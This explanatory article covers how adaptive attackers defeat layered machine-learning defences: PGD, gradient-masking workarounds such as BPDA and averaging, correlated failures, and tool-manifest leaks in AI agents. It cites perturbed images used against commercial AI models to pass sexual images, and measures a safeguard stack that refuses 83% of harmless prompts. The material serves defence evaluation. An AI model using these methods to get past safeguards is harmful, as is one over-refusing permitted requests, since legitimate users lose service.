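# Attacks on the components of a defence, and how designers reason about adaptive attackers

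## Defences built from parts and attackers who know the design

In machine learning, a defence is anything engineers add to a model to keep its output correct, or at least harmless, when someone has chosen the input to make it fail. A typical defence combines a filter that cleans the input, a detector that flags signs of tampering, an uncertainty estimator that scores how likely the model's output is to be wrong, a fusion step that merges readings from several sensors, and a rule that turns their outputs into a decision. Because each component has its own inputs and outputs, an attacker who knows how they fit together can target just one of them.

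Much of the vocabulary for such attacks comes from image classification, where the quantities are easiest to measure.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an example that almost every introduction repeats. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern of noise computed from the network itself, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (The confidences come from the picture's caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints it.) The two pictures look the same to a person, and no input value changed by more than 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which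 is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model adds up *n* input values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have an average size of *m*. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε × *m* × *n*. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, it rises by 7, although no single input has changed enough for anyone to notice. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the changes it makes to the sum mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear sums, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

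The classifiers of 2014 had this problem, and more recent models still do. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques about a decade old to perturb images against publicly available image encoders. They then sent the images to commercial models whose internals they could not inspect, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or pass a sexual image as acceptable, they measured success rates between 22% and 100% across six models.

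### Threat models

A claim that a defence works means little until its designer says which attackers it works against. A threat model states the designer's assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the designer's claim.

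An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the particular wrong label the attacker wants. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants the classifier to label a malicious program "harmless" and gains nothing when it labels a harmless program "malicious".

A threat model usually limits how much the attacker can change an input. The largest change allowed is called the perturbation budget, written ε. If *x* is the original, *x′* the altered version and *D* a measure of distance, the attacker must keep *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε. For images, the most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 8/255 a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and every pixel can change by that much at once. Many papers write the same budget as 0.031 or 8. Another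 common measure is the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Real attackers are not limited to tiny changes. Someone who wants to get a picture past a filter can rotate or crop it. Carlini and colleagues concede this but keep the limit, arguing that although robustness to tiny changes does not imply robustness in practice, a defence that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too.

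Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and weights and can compute anything from them, including gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives a score for every possible class or word, or only the final answer. Limiting attackers to black-box access protects a model less than it seems to, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An image that one model gets wrong will often defeat another with a different architecture and different training data, and Zhang and colleagues relied on this transfer in their attack.

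Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, is that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the whole mechanism works. The defence may still rely on a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, as long as the defender can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system. It can therefore rely on random numbers that it draws afresh for each input, but not on one fixed random vector that it adds to every output, since an attacker can recover that vector by subtraction.

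In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 when the attacker has full white-box access. An attack that needs a larger budget may still be informative, but it does not refute that claim.

### Static and adaptive attackers

For defences with several parts, the most important distinction between attackers is whether they know the defence, rather than whether they know the model. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defines two attackers, both with white-box access to the model. The static attacker does not know that any defence is in place, and so generates adversarial examples by existing methods without tailoring them. The adaptive attacker knows which defences surround the model and designs the attack to defeat them. Athalye and colleagues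 add that an adaptive attack comes after the designer has specified the defence completely. If the designer then changes something, the attacker can design a new attack against the changed version.

An attacker can adapt to a defence without white-box access to it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, include an intermediate attacker who knows what kind of detector is in use and how its owners trained it, but has no copy. This attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, defeats it, and hopes that the result transfers to the original. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate a web browser, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules and may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, but has no access to weights or gradients. *TriShieldRAG*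 (2026) describes a layered defence for a language model that answers from retrieved documents. An attacker with even less access, who had only read the specification, defeated that defence.

### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks on images run some version of one loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard choice under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

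xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The altered image after *t* steps is xₜ, and *y* is the correct label. θ is the model's weights, which the attacker can read but not change. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from *y*. The symbol ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each value moves in that direction. Proj (for "project") moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside, which under an ℓ∞ budget means clipping each value.

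If a pixel starts at 120, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the loss keeps rising as the value rises, the attack moves the pixel to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. The next step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128, where it stays. In practice, the attack begins at a random point inside the budget, and the attacker may repeat it from several such points in case one run gets stuck.

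The older fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. These attacks change the image to increase the loss, while ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to reduce it. Mądry and colleagues combined the two in what they call a min-max problem. Their method, called adversarial training, ran PGD at each stage of training to find damaging versions of the training images, then adjusted the weights to classify those versions correctly.

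In the loop, *L* can be any quantity that rises as the attack gets closer to its goal, not only the classifier's ordinary loss. It can depend on a detector's score or an uncertainty estimate, for example, and the other symbols keep their meaning. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call the choice of loss the key component of any adaptive attack. In some defences, gradient masking makes the gradient useless without eliminating the adversarial inputs, so the attacker must also find a substitute for the gradient.

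### One defence, three places to aim

A system that sorts photographs might have four components. An input filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which smooths away small irregularities. A classifier labels the smoothed photograph. An uncertainty estimator gives the label a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means the label is probably wrong. Finally, a confidence gate accepts the label if the uncertainty score is below 0.3 and otherwise passes the photograph to a person.

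Feature squeezing, a published defence that He and colleagues examined, runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It measures the differences between the three outputs and rejects the image if the largest exceeds a threshold. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against static attacks, on a test set that was half benign and half adversarial.

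An attacker could start with the filter, which is meant to remove the perturbation, and search for a perturbation that survives smoothing. The attacker can do this by including the filter in the search and checking how the classifier labels each smoothed image. Warren He and colleagues used this method against a median filter on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They succeeded on every image they attacked, with an average change of 0.205 in ℓ2 distance, no larger than the 0.214 they needed without the filter.

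The uncertainty estimator is a second target, because a wrong label gets through the gate whenever its uncertainty score is low. The panda case shows that an attacker may get a low score without trying. Goodfellow and colleagues were not trying to get past a gate, but if one had used GoogLeNet's own confidence with a 90% threshold, it would have accepted the gibbon label at 99.3% and sent the original panda image, at 57.7%, to a human reviewer.

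The attacker can also target the rule. If the threshold is 0.3, the attacker only has to lower the uncertainty score to 0.29, not to zero. An attacker can also raise the scores of ordinary photographs to 0.31, so that the gate sends every one of them to a person. This makes the system useless even though it never accepts a wrong label. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker needs one altered image that gets past the filter, the classifier and the gate within a single budget. Designers who combine components are relying on this being much harder than getting past any one of them.

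### Three measures

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. It therefore depends on which attacks have been tried, as the results of Mądry and colleagues show for one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
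| PGD, computed on an ordinarily trained copy and transferred | 86.0% |
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The robust accuracy here is 45.8%. A designer who had stopped at the transferred attack could have reported 86%, and a stronger attack than any in the table might reduce accuracy below 45.8%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

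When a defence is tested against several attacks, accuracy should be counted image by image. Suppose that, out of ten images, attack A succeeds on images 1 to 3 and attack B on images 4 and 5. Accuracy is 70% under A and 80% under B, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 50%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the 50% figure.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. It depends on which attempts are counted. He and colleagues, for instance, attack only images that the classifier had already labelled correctly. Counted that way, the fall in accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8% in the table is a success rate of about 48%, since the attack turned 41.5 of every 87.3 correct answers into wrong ones.

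AUROC evaluates a score rather than a decision, so it is the usual metric for detectors and uncertainty estimators. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, an uncertainty estimator might give two wrong outputs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right outputs scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong output has the higher score in five of the six wrong–right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If an attacker then lowers the scores of the two wrong outputs to 0.25 and 0.1, only one of the six pairs is ranked correctly. The AUROC drops to about 0.17, which is below the chance level of 0.5 because the estimator now usually rates wrong outputs as safer than right ones.

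AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of legitimate inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. A detector in use has one threshold, so its results at that point on the curve can be more informative than the area. When Carlini and Wagner tried two detectors on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of the adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of the legitimate ones.

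### How adaptive testing became the norm

In 2017 hardly anyone who proposed a defence tested it against an adaptive attacker. Carlini and Wagner took ten published detectors and defeated all of them with new loss functions. One detector, tested on handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of adversarial images when the attack did not account for it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than in the earlier attack.

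Tramèr and colleagues found that by 2018 about a third of new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading venue, and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from leading conferences and circumvented every one with well-known tools. They concluded that many designers had taken an adaptive attack that had broken another defence and run it without tailoring it to their own. They also observed that an elaborate defence often depends on one or two of its components, and that attacking only those tends to be simpler and more effective.

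The habit of testing defences against adaptive attacks did not carry over to language models. Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve language-model defences with adaptive attacks, judged in 2025 that testing there was worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Designers were replaying fixed lists of known attack prompts, or running generic search algorithms with little compute. Part of the reason is that replaying a fixed list is much easier than attacking text adaptively. PGD is reliable on images and takes little compute, but text comes in discrete units, and automated attacks on it are slow, unreliable and still regularly outperformed by skilled people. For web agents, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* still described adaptive evaluation in November 2026 as "limited in scope".

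## When the weakest part sets the strength of the whole

Security engineers often say that a defence is only as strong as its weakest part, which is true when an attacker has to defeat only one part but false when the attacker has to defeat all of them.

### One failure or all of them

Reliability engineers distinguish two basic arrangements of parts. Parts are in series if the whole fails when any one of them fails, like the links of a chain. They are in parallel if the whole fails only when all of them fail, like the engines of an aircraft that can fly on any one of them.

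Suppose a defence has five parts, and each fails on 2% of inputs, independently of the others. If the parts are in series, any one failure breaks the defence, so it fails on 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ of inputs, or about 9.6%. If they are in parallel, the defence fails only when all five parts fail, which happens on 0.02⁵ of inputs, or about three in a billion. The defence therefore fails about 30 million times as often in series as in parallel.

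In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian uses city walls to show when the weakest part of a defence sets its strength. A city with one wall of uneven height is only as safe as the wall's lowest point, but if it has several walls, its safety depends on the highest one. Varian also shows that when a system depends on whoever makes the least effort, and effort is a greater burden for some people than for others, adding people makes the system less reliable.

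A parallel defence fails only when all its parts fail, so it cannot fail more often than its best part. The saying that the weakest part sets the strength of the whole is therefore wrong for parallel defences.

Writers on attack graphs, which map the routes an intruder could take, use "series" and "parallel" in the opposite way to reliability engineers. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, describe controls as being in series when the attacker has to beat each one in turn, which a reliability engineer would call a parallel defence.

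### Parts that fail together

The figure of three in a billion assumes that the parts fail independently. In practice they often fail on the same inputs. A blurred photograph, for example, is hard for any classifier.

Let *B*₁ be 1 when the first part fails on an input and 0 when it works, and define *B*₂ in the same way for the second part. Their averages are the two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *B*₁*B*₂ is 1 only when both parts fail, so its average is the joint failure rate. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

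cov(*B*₁, *B*₂) = P(both fail) − *p*₁*p*₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two parts of a defence each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail together on 1% of inputs. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, where 0.09 is 0.1 × 0.9, the variance of each part's failures. With a correlation of 1, both fail on 10%, so the second part adds nothing.

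In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested language models that screen an AI agent's actions. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

The gap in risk between independent and correlated failures widens with more parts. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer.

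When parts are in series, correlation has the opposite effect and makes the whole less likely to fail. If two parts each fail on 10% of inputs, at least one fails on 19% of inputs when their failures are independent, but on only 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. The figure is lower because more of their failures fall on the same inputs.

### What an attacker changes

Failure rates are averages over some collection of inputs, but an attacker chooses the input. To defeat a parallel defence, the attacker needs only one permitted input on which every part fails. However rare such an input is, the defence is defeated if one exists and the attacker can find it.

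Under a budget of 8/255, each pixel value in an image can take up to 17 values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the attacker can choose from up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of it, a number with 3,780 digits. Even if only three in a billion defeated all five parts, the number of successful versions would still have more than 3,770 digits. Random guessing would rarely find one, but an attacker who can follow gradients can use them to guide the search.

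Attackers without access to gradients can still try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the defence, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. At 5.5% per attempt, eighteen attempts give about the same chance. Even if an attempt must beat every component to succeed, the defence has to stop every attempt, and the attacker needs only one to get through.

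When two layers of a defence fail independently in tests, that is weak evidence that the defence is secure. Yang found that a layer of fixed rules and a language-model judge failed almost independently, but did not test them against an adaptive attacker. Yang warns that the result offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the inputs both layers miss.

Against a series defence, the attacker chooses which part to attack. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) models a defender who tries to make the least expensive attack as expensive as possible. It adapts results on testing a machine's parts one by one to learn, at the lowest expected cost, whether the machine works. An attacker who applies these results starts with the part that has the lowest ratio of attack cost to chance of success.

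When breaking any one part defeats the whole defence, the best part to attack first may not be the cheapest. Suppose attacking part A costs 10 and succeeds half the time, while attacking part B costs 6 and succeeds 20% of the time. Starting with A costs 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 13 on average, and starting with B costs 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. Against a parallel defence, where the attacker must break every layer, the attacker should begin with the layer most likely to stop the attack relative to the cost of attacking it, because if that layer holds, attacking the others is pointless.

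A part can also be weak because beating it opens many further routes. In an example from Tan and colleagues, an attacker can take a slow route that always works, or beat one control that opens twenty quick routes, each with a 10% chance of success. An attacker who treats these as twenty separate routes, each with its own first control, takes the slow one. An attacker who realises they only need to beat the first control once chooses the quick routes instead, and gets more than twice the expected payoff (0.177 against 0.082, on a scale where faster success is worth more).

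### How the attacker's goal reverses the arrangement

Suppose five filters screen requests to a service, and any one of them can refuse a request. An attacker who wants to get a harmful request through has to get past all five, so the filters are in parallel. An attacker who wants the service to refuse legitimate requests, perhaps to make it useless to a competitor's customers, has to set off only one filter, so against that attacker the filters are in series.

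Filters in series also affect legitimate users, whose requests must pass every filter. If each of five filters wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, the service refuses 9.6% of them. The actual refusal rate can be higher than the individual rates suggest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured a stack of safeguards around a language model that refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with an estimate of 60% from combining the safeguards' individual rates. Such estimates can be wrong partly because a safeguard that rewrites a prompt changes what the next one receives.

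The designer can require more than one filter to object before the service refuses:

| Objections needed to refuse | Filters to get past with a harmful request | Filters to set off with a legitimate one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Each row adds up to six, and with *n* filters the total is always *n* + 1, so a voting threshold that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. Whether a threshold is safe also depends on how many filters an attacker could plausibly control.

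The same reversal occurs outside machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the Internet's thirteen root name servers, which hold the top level of the directory that turns web addresses into machine addresses. Any one of them can keep the service going, so an attacker who wants to shut it down has to disable all thirteen. But an attacker who wants to corrupt the directory might need to break into only one, if compromising that one lets the attacker subvert the others.

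### Tool manifests

An AI agent might use one tool to read a private document and another to send a message. Some security systems give each tool a manifest that declares what the tool reads and where its output may go. An enforcement engine tracks data from tool to tool and blocks any transfer the manifests do not allow. The manifests are in series, because if the manifest for one confidential source wrongly allows its data out, an attacker can steal that data however good the other manifests are.

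Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, measured this effect at different catalogue sizes, generating 2,000 synthetic catalogues for each size. Confidential sources made up 30% of the tools in each catalogue, and each source had an 8% chance of a manifest that wrongly let its data out. Karunanithi tried to send data from every confidential source to an outside address, through up to two intermediate tools, and counted a catalogue as vulnerable if the engine allowed at least one attempt.

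| Tools | Confidential sources | Attacks blocked | Vulnerable catalogues, independent errors | Vulnerable catalogues, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | about 92% | 22% | 14% |
| 50 | 15 | about 92% | 71% | 26% |
| 100 | 30 | about 92% | 91% | 30% |
| 200 | 60 | about 92% | 99.4% | 35% |
| 400 | 120 | about 92% | 100% | 39% |

The share of attacks blocked stays flat because each attack starts from one source and depends on that source's manifest, which is right 92% of the time however large the catalogue is. But a catalogue is safe only if all its source manifests are right. With *S* sources and independent errors, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.92ˢ, the same formula as for five parts in series. To keep that chance below 5%, the error rate per manifest has to be below 1.7% with three sources and below 0.043% with 120.

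Karunanithi acknowledges that the rising curve follows from the arithmetic. The experiment tested whether an engine would do better than the formula, since a strict manifest on an intermediate tool could cut off a leak further along. The engine did no better, and a second engine made the same decision on all 488,400 paths that Karunanithi ran through both. However, the intermediate tools in these tests passed on whatever permissions they received, so catalogues with stricter intermediate tools might be safer.

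The last column of the table drops the assumption that errors are independent. Karunanithi had fifteen language models write manifests for the same 19 sensitive sources, and found that a model that was too permissive with one source tended to be too permissive with others. With errors clustered to that degree, 60 sources carry about the same risk as five independent ones (95% interval 3.4 to 9.2). Fewer catalogues are vulnerable, but the vulnerable ones have an average of 13.7 holes instead of 4.8. The estimate is rough, because twelve of the fifteen models were small, and they made errors far more often than the 8% in the simulation.

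Karunanithi also tested 114 real tools from four open-source servers, including GitHub's. The fifteen models wrote manifests from the tools' descriptions, and Karunanithi checked the manifests against rules written by the developers of one of the engines. The manifests blocked 89% of attacks on average, yet nine of the fifteen catalogues were vulnerable. When the models also received a written policy, Claude Fable 5.1's manifests blocked 92 of 93 attacks, but its catalogue was still vulnerable.

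"Vulnerable" here means that a path exists, which may overstate the danger from an attacker who does not know where to look. A test can also understate the danger by missing paths. Karunanithi spread the simulated errors over web requests, email and files, in the proportions the models had produced from descriptions alone. A test that tried only web requests found 30% of the 200-tool catalogues vulnerable, while a test that tried all three found 99.4%.

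### Redundancy and diversity

A parallel defence needs parts that fail on different inputs. Two identical filters usually fail on the same inputs, so an attacker who beats one has beaten both. Littlewood and Strigini, whose background was in software reliability, thought some security specialists were overgeneralising when they concluded that redundancy is useless against deliberate attack. Breaking into thirteen servers takes thirteen times the work if each has its own well-chosen password, but hardly more work than breaking into one if they all run software with the same flaw.

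They also had to defend the use of probability, since many people in security held that deliberate attacks are not random. They answered that the defender still does not know which attack will come next or whether it will work. Software engineers had once raised a similar objection about bugs. A bug may cause a failure every time a particular input arrives, but nobody knows when that input will arrive.

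Software engineers tried diversity by having separate teams write programs for the same task. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. Experiments found that the failures were strongly correlated, so the combined systems were much less reliable than independence would imply, though still a lot more reliable, on average, than single programs.

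Littlewood and Strigini use a model from that research to explain how correlation arises even between carefully separated parts. Let θ_A(*x*) be the probability that detector A misses attack *x*, and let *Q*_A be its average over all the attacks that arrive. Define θ_B and *Q*_B similarly for detector B. Even if the two detectors fail independently on any particular attack,

P(both miss) = *Q*_A*Q*_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

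The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack, and each detector misses 19% of the first type and 1% of the second. Each misses 10% overall, and together they miss 1.81%. Now suppose B instead misses 1% of the first type and 19% of the second. Each detector still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19%.

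The difference is even larger if the attacker can choose the type. Against the two similar detectors, choosing the first type raises the joint miss rate from 1.81% to 3.61%. Against the complementary pair, the joint miss rate is 0.19% for either type, so choosing doesn't help the attacker.

Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make parts fail differently. Separation removes shared causes of failure, for instance by running two detectors on different machines, and can at best make their failures independent. Forced diversity means building the parts in different ways, in the hope that their flaws will differ. Tailored diversity makes each part strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others, as with the complementary detectors. They found that most security proposals of the time used separation or forced diversity, and that none of those they reviewed explained how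 to choose between diverse designs.

The two best detectors may not make the best pair. Choosing a good pair requires knowing each detector's miss rate for each type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini found that published tests often gave only averages.

### Whether more layers still help

Correlation between failures reduces the benefit of a second layer but rarely removes it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. If both layers fail at the same rate *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, adding the second lowers the failure rate by (1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the failure rate falls by 4.5 percentage points, half as much as it would with independent layers.

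A layer can also be useful without stopping the attack. OscarD (2025) notes in a forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, that even a weak layer can delay attackers, alert the defender and use up the attackers' resources. This matters most against attackers who have to make many attempts, because each attempt is another chance to notice them.

The post presents defence in depth as a choice between several layers and one very secure one. A commenter objected that safety engineers add barriers because no barrier is perfect, and do not see this as a reason to accept weaker ones. OscarD replied that money spent on extra layers cannot be spent on strengthening existing ones. Suppose the same budget buys either one filter that misses 5% of attacks or two that each miss 10%. By the joint-failure formula, the pair is better only if the correlation between their failures is below about 0.44.

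OscarD mainly worries that weak layers may all fail together against an intelligent attacker, which would make the correlation much higher than that. In the post's example, a state-level attacker could use previously unknown software flaws to get past any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs. One highly secure layer would protect better against such an attacker than all of them combined. Extra layers also interact, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes it harder for designers to check that the whole defence works.

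## How an attack on one part of a defence is constructed

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and described their attempts in order, including some that failed. They started with each defence's paper and source code, looking for reasons the designers' own tests might have missed an attack. Then they wrote a loss function and chose a way to optimise it. If the attack fell short, they worked out why and tried again.

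They kept every attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only after a simpler attack had failed. A simple attack has fewer parts that could be faulty, so the cause of a failure is easier to find.

### Finding the part that matters

One of the thirteen, a "generative classifier" that Li and colleagues published in 2019, uses three neural networks, random sampling and a detector. It computes four scores for each possible label, combines them into a total, and picks the label with the highest total. The detector then rejects the image if the probabilities across the labels look unusual. Standard attacks had not reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, even with a budget of 25/255.

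Tramèr and colleagues found that three of the four scores hardly varied from one label to another, so they had little effect on which label had the highest total. They ran PGD against the remaining score alone, and accuracy dropped below 5% on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Although the attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

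Tramèr and colleagues call this approach "identify and target important defense parts", and they used it on six of the thirteen defences. The attacker can leave out some parts of a defence, but should still include any input filter that has a usable gradient. Bafna and colleagues, for example, had proposed a filter that compresses and reconstructs each image to protect against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. They tested it only on images altered to fool the unfiltered classifier. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack through the filter and classifier together, and succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels per digit, compared with about 15 for an undefended classifier.

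### A loss that measures progress

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found that many designers had tested their defences with inconsistent losses. Even a perfect optimiser can maximise such a loss without defeating the defence.

A defence by Yin and colleagues has an ordinary classifier and ten detectors, one for each class. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the defence uses only the cat detector to accept or reject it. The designers' adaptive attack altered a picture of, say, a dog until the classifier mislabelled it, and then raised the highest score among the nine detectors for wrong classes. If the label was "cat" but the truck detector had the highest score, the attack was raising a score that did not affect the outcome.

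Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong label as the target, changed the image until the classifier gave that label, and then raised the score of only that label's detector. They repeated this for all nine wrong labels and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

An inconsistent loss sometimes still works. Against three models that decide by majority vote, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities, although an attacker needs only two of the three votes. Accuracy fell to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

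### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that points in a useful direction, and gradient masking removes it. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a design can cause this. The gradient may be missing or wrong because a component rounds its input or a calculation runs out of numerical precision. It may be random because a component makes new random choices on every run. Or it may shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control because the defence passes its input through a network many times.

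Sometimes the way a defence is coded makes its gradients unstable. Verma and Swami's defence, which combines many networks, did this by squeezing each output into the range from 0 to 1 and later taking logarithms. Tramèr and colleagues removed both steps and used a more stable loss. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to below 20%, and then to below 5% when they targeted each wrong label in turn and repeated the runs.

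When an attacker cannot simply remove the troublesome part, the standard tool is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Suppose a filter *p* cleans an image before a classifier *F* labels it, and write *u* = *p*(*x*) for the filtered image. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as

∇ₓ L(F(p(x)), y) = Jₚ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(F(u), y)

Here *J*ₚ is the table of derivatives that gives how fast each filtered pixel changes with each original pixel. If the filter rounds pixel values, those derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole product. BPDA runs the real filter forwards to get *u*, but in the gradient it replaces *J*ₚ with the derivatives of a smooth function *q* that gives roughly the same output as *p*. Most filters return an image much like the one they receive, so *q*(*x*) = *x* is often good enough. The formula then becomes

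∇ₓ L(F(p(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(F(u), y)

For example, a filter that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 turns both 100 and 101 into 96, so its true slope at 100 is zero. But it turns 108 into 112, so its output rises with its input over a longer distance. The stand-in captures this trend but is wrong about each small change, so the attack usually needs more steps.

For a part that makes random choices, the attacker averages. This is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If *F*ᵣ is the defence with random choices *r*, and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are independent draws of those choices, then

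∇ₓ E[L(Fᵣ(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(F_rᵢ(x), y)

The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of *n*, so 40 draws reduce it about sixfold.

Tramèr and colleagues needed both BPDA and averaging against ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and estimates the missing values. Its designers had used BPDA but had not averaged. Repeating their attack left accuracy at 35%, and averaging over 40 random masks at each step lowered it to 15%. In a second version of ME-Net, which added adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. ME-Net probably did worse because its designers had trained it on examples from the weaker attack, so it did not learn to resist the stronger one.

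The strength of an attack on a random defence can depend on what the attacker averages. Mixup Inference, for example, blends each input with other randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends at every step of the attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the underlying model's 42.5% without the defence.

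Averaging the gradient helps even against a defence with no randomness. Xiao and colleagues built a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer, so its output changes abruptly when the image changes slightly. They intended this to make the gradient useless to an attacker. They reported 50% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

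### Telling a failed attack from a strong defence

An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues list some expectations that, if violated, are warning signs of gradient masking. PGD with many steps should beat a single step, and an attacker who can read the weights should beat one who can't. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. Attacks should succeed more often with a larger perturbation budget, and always with an unlimited one.

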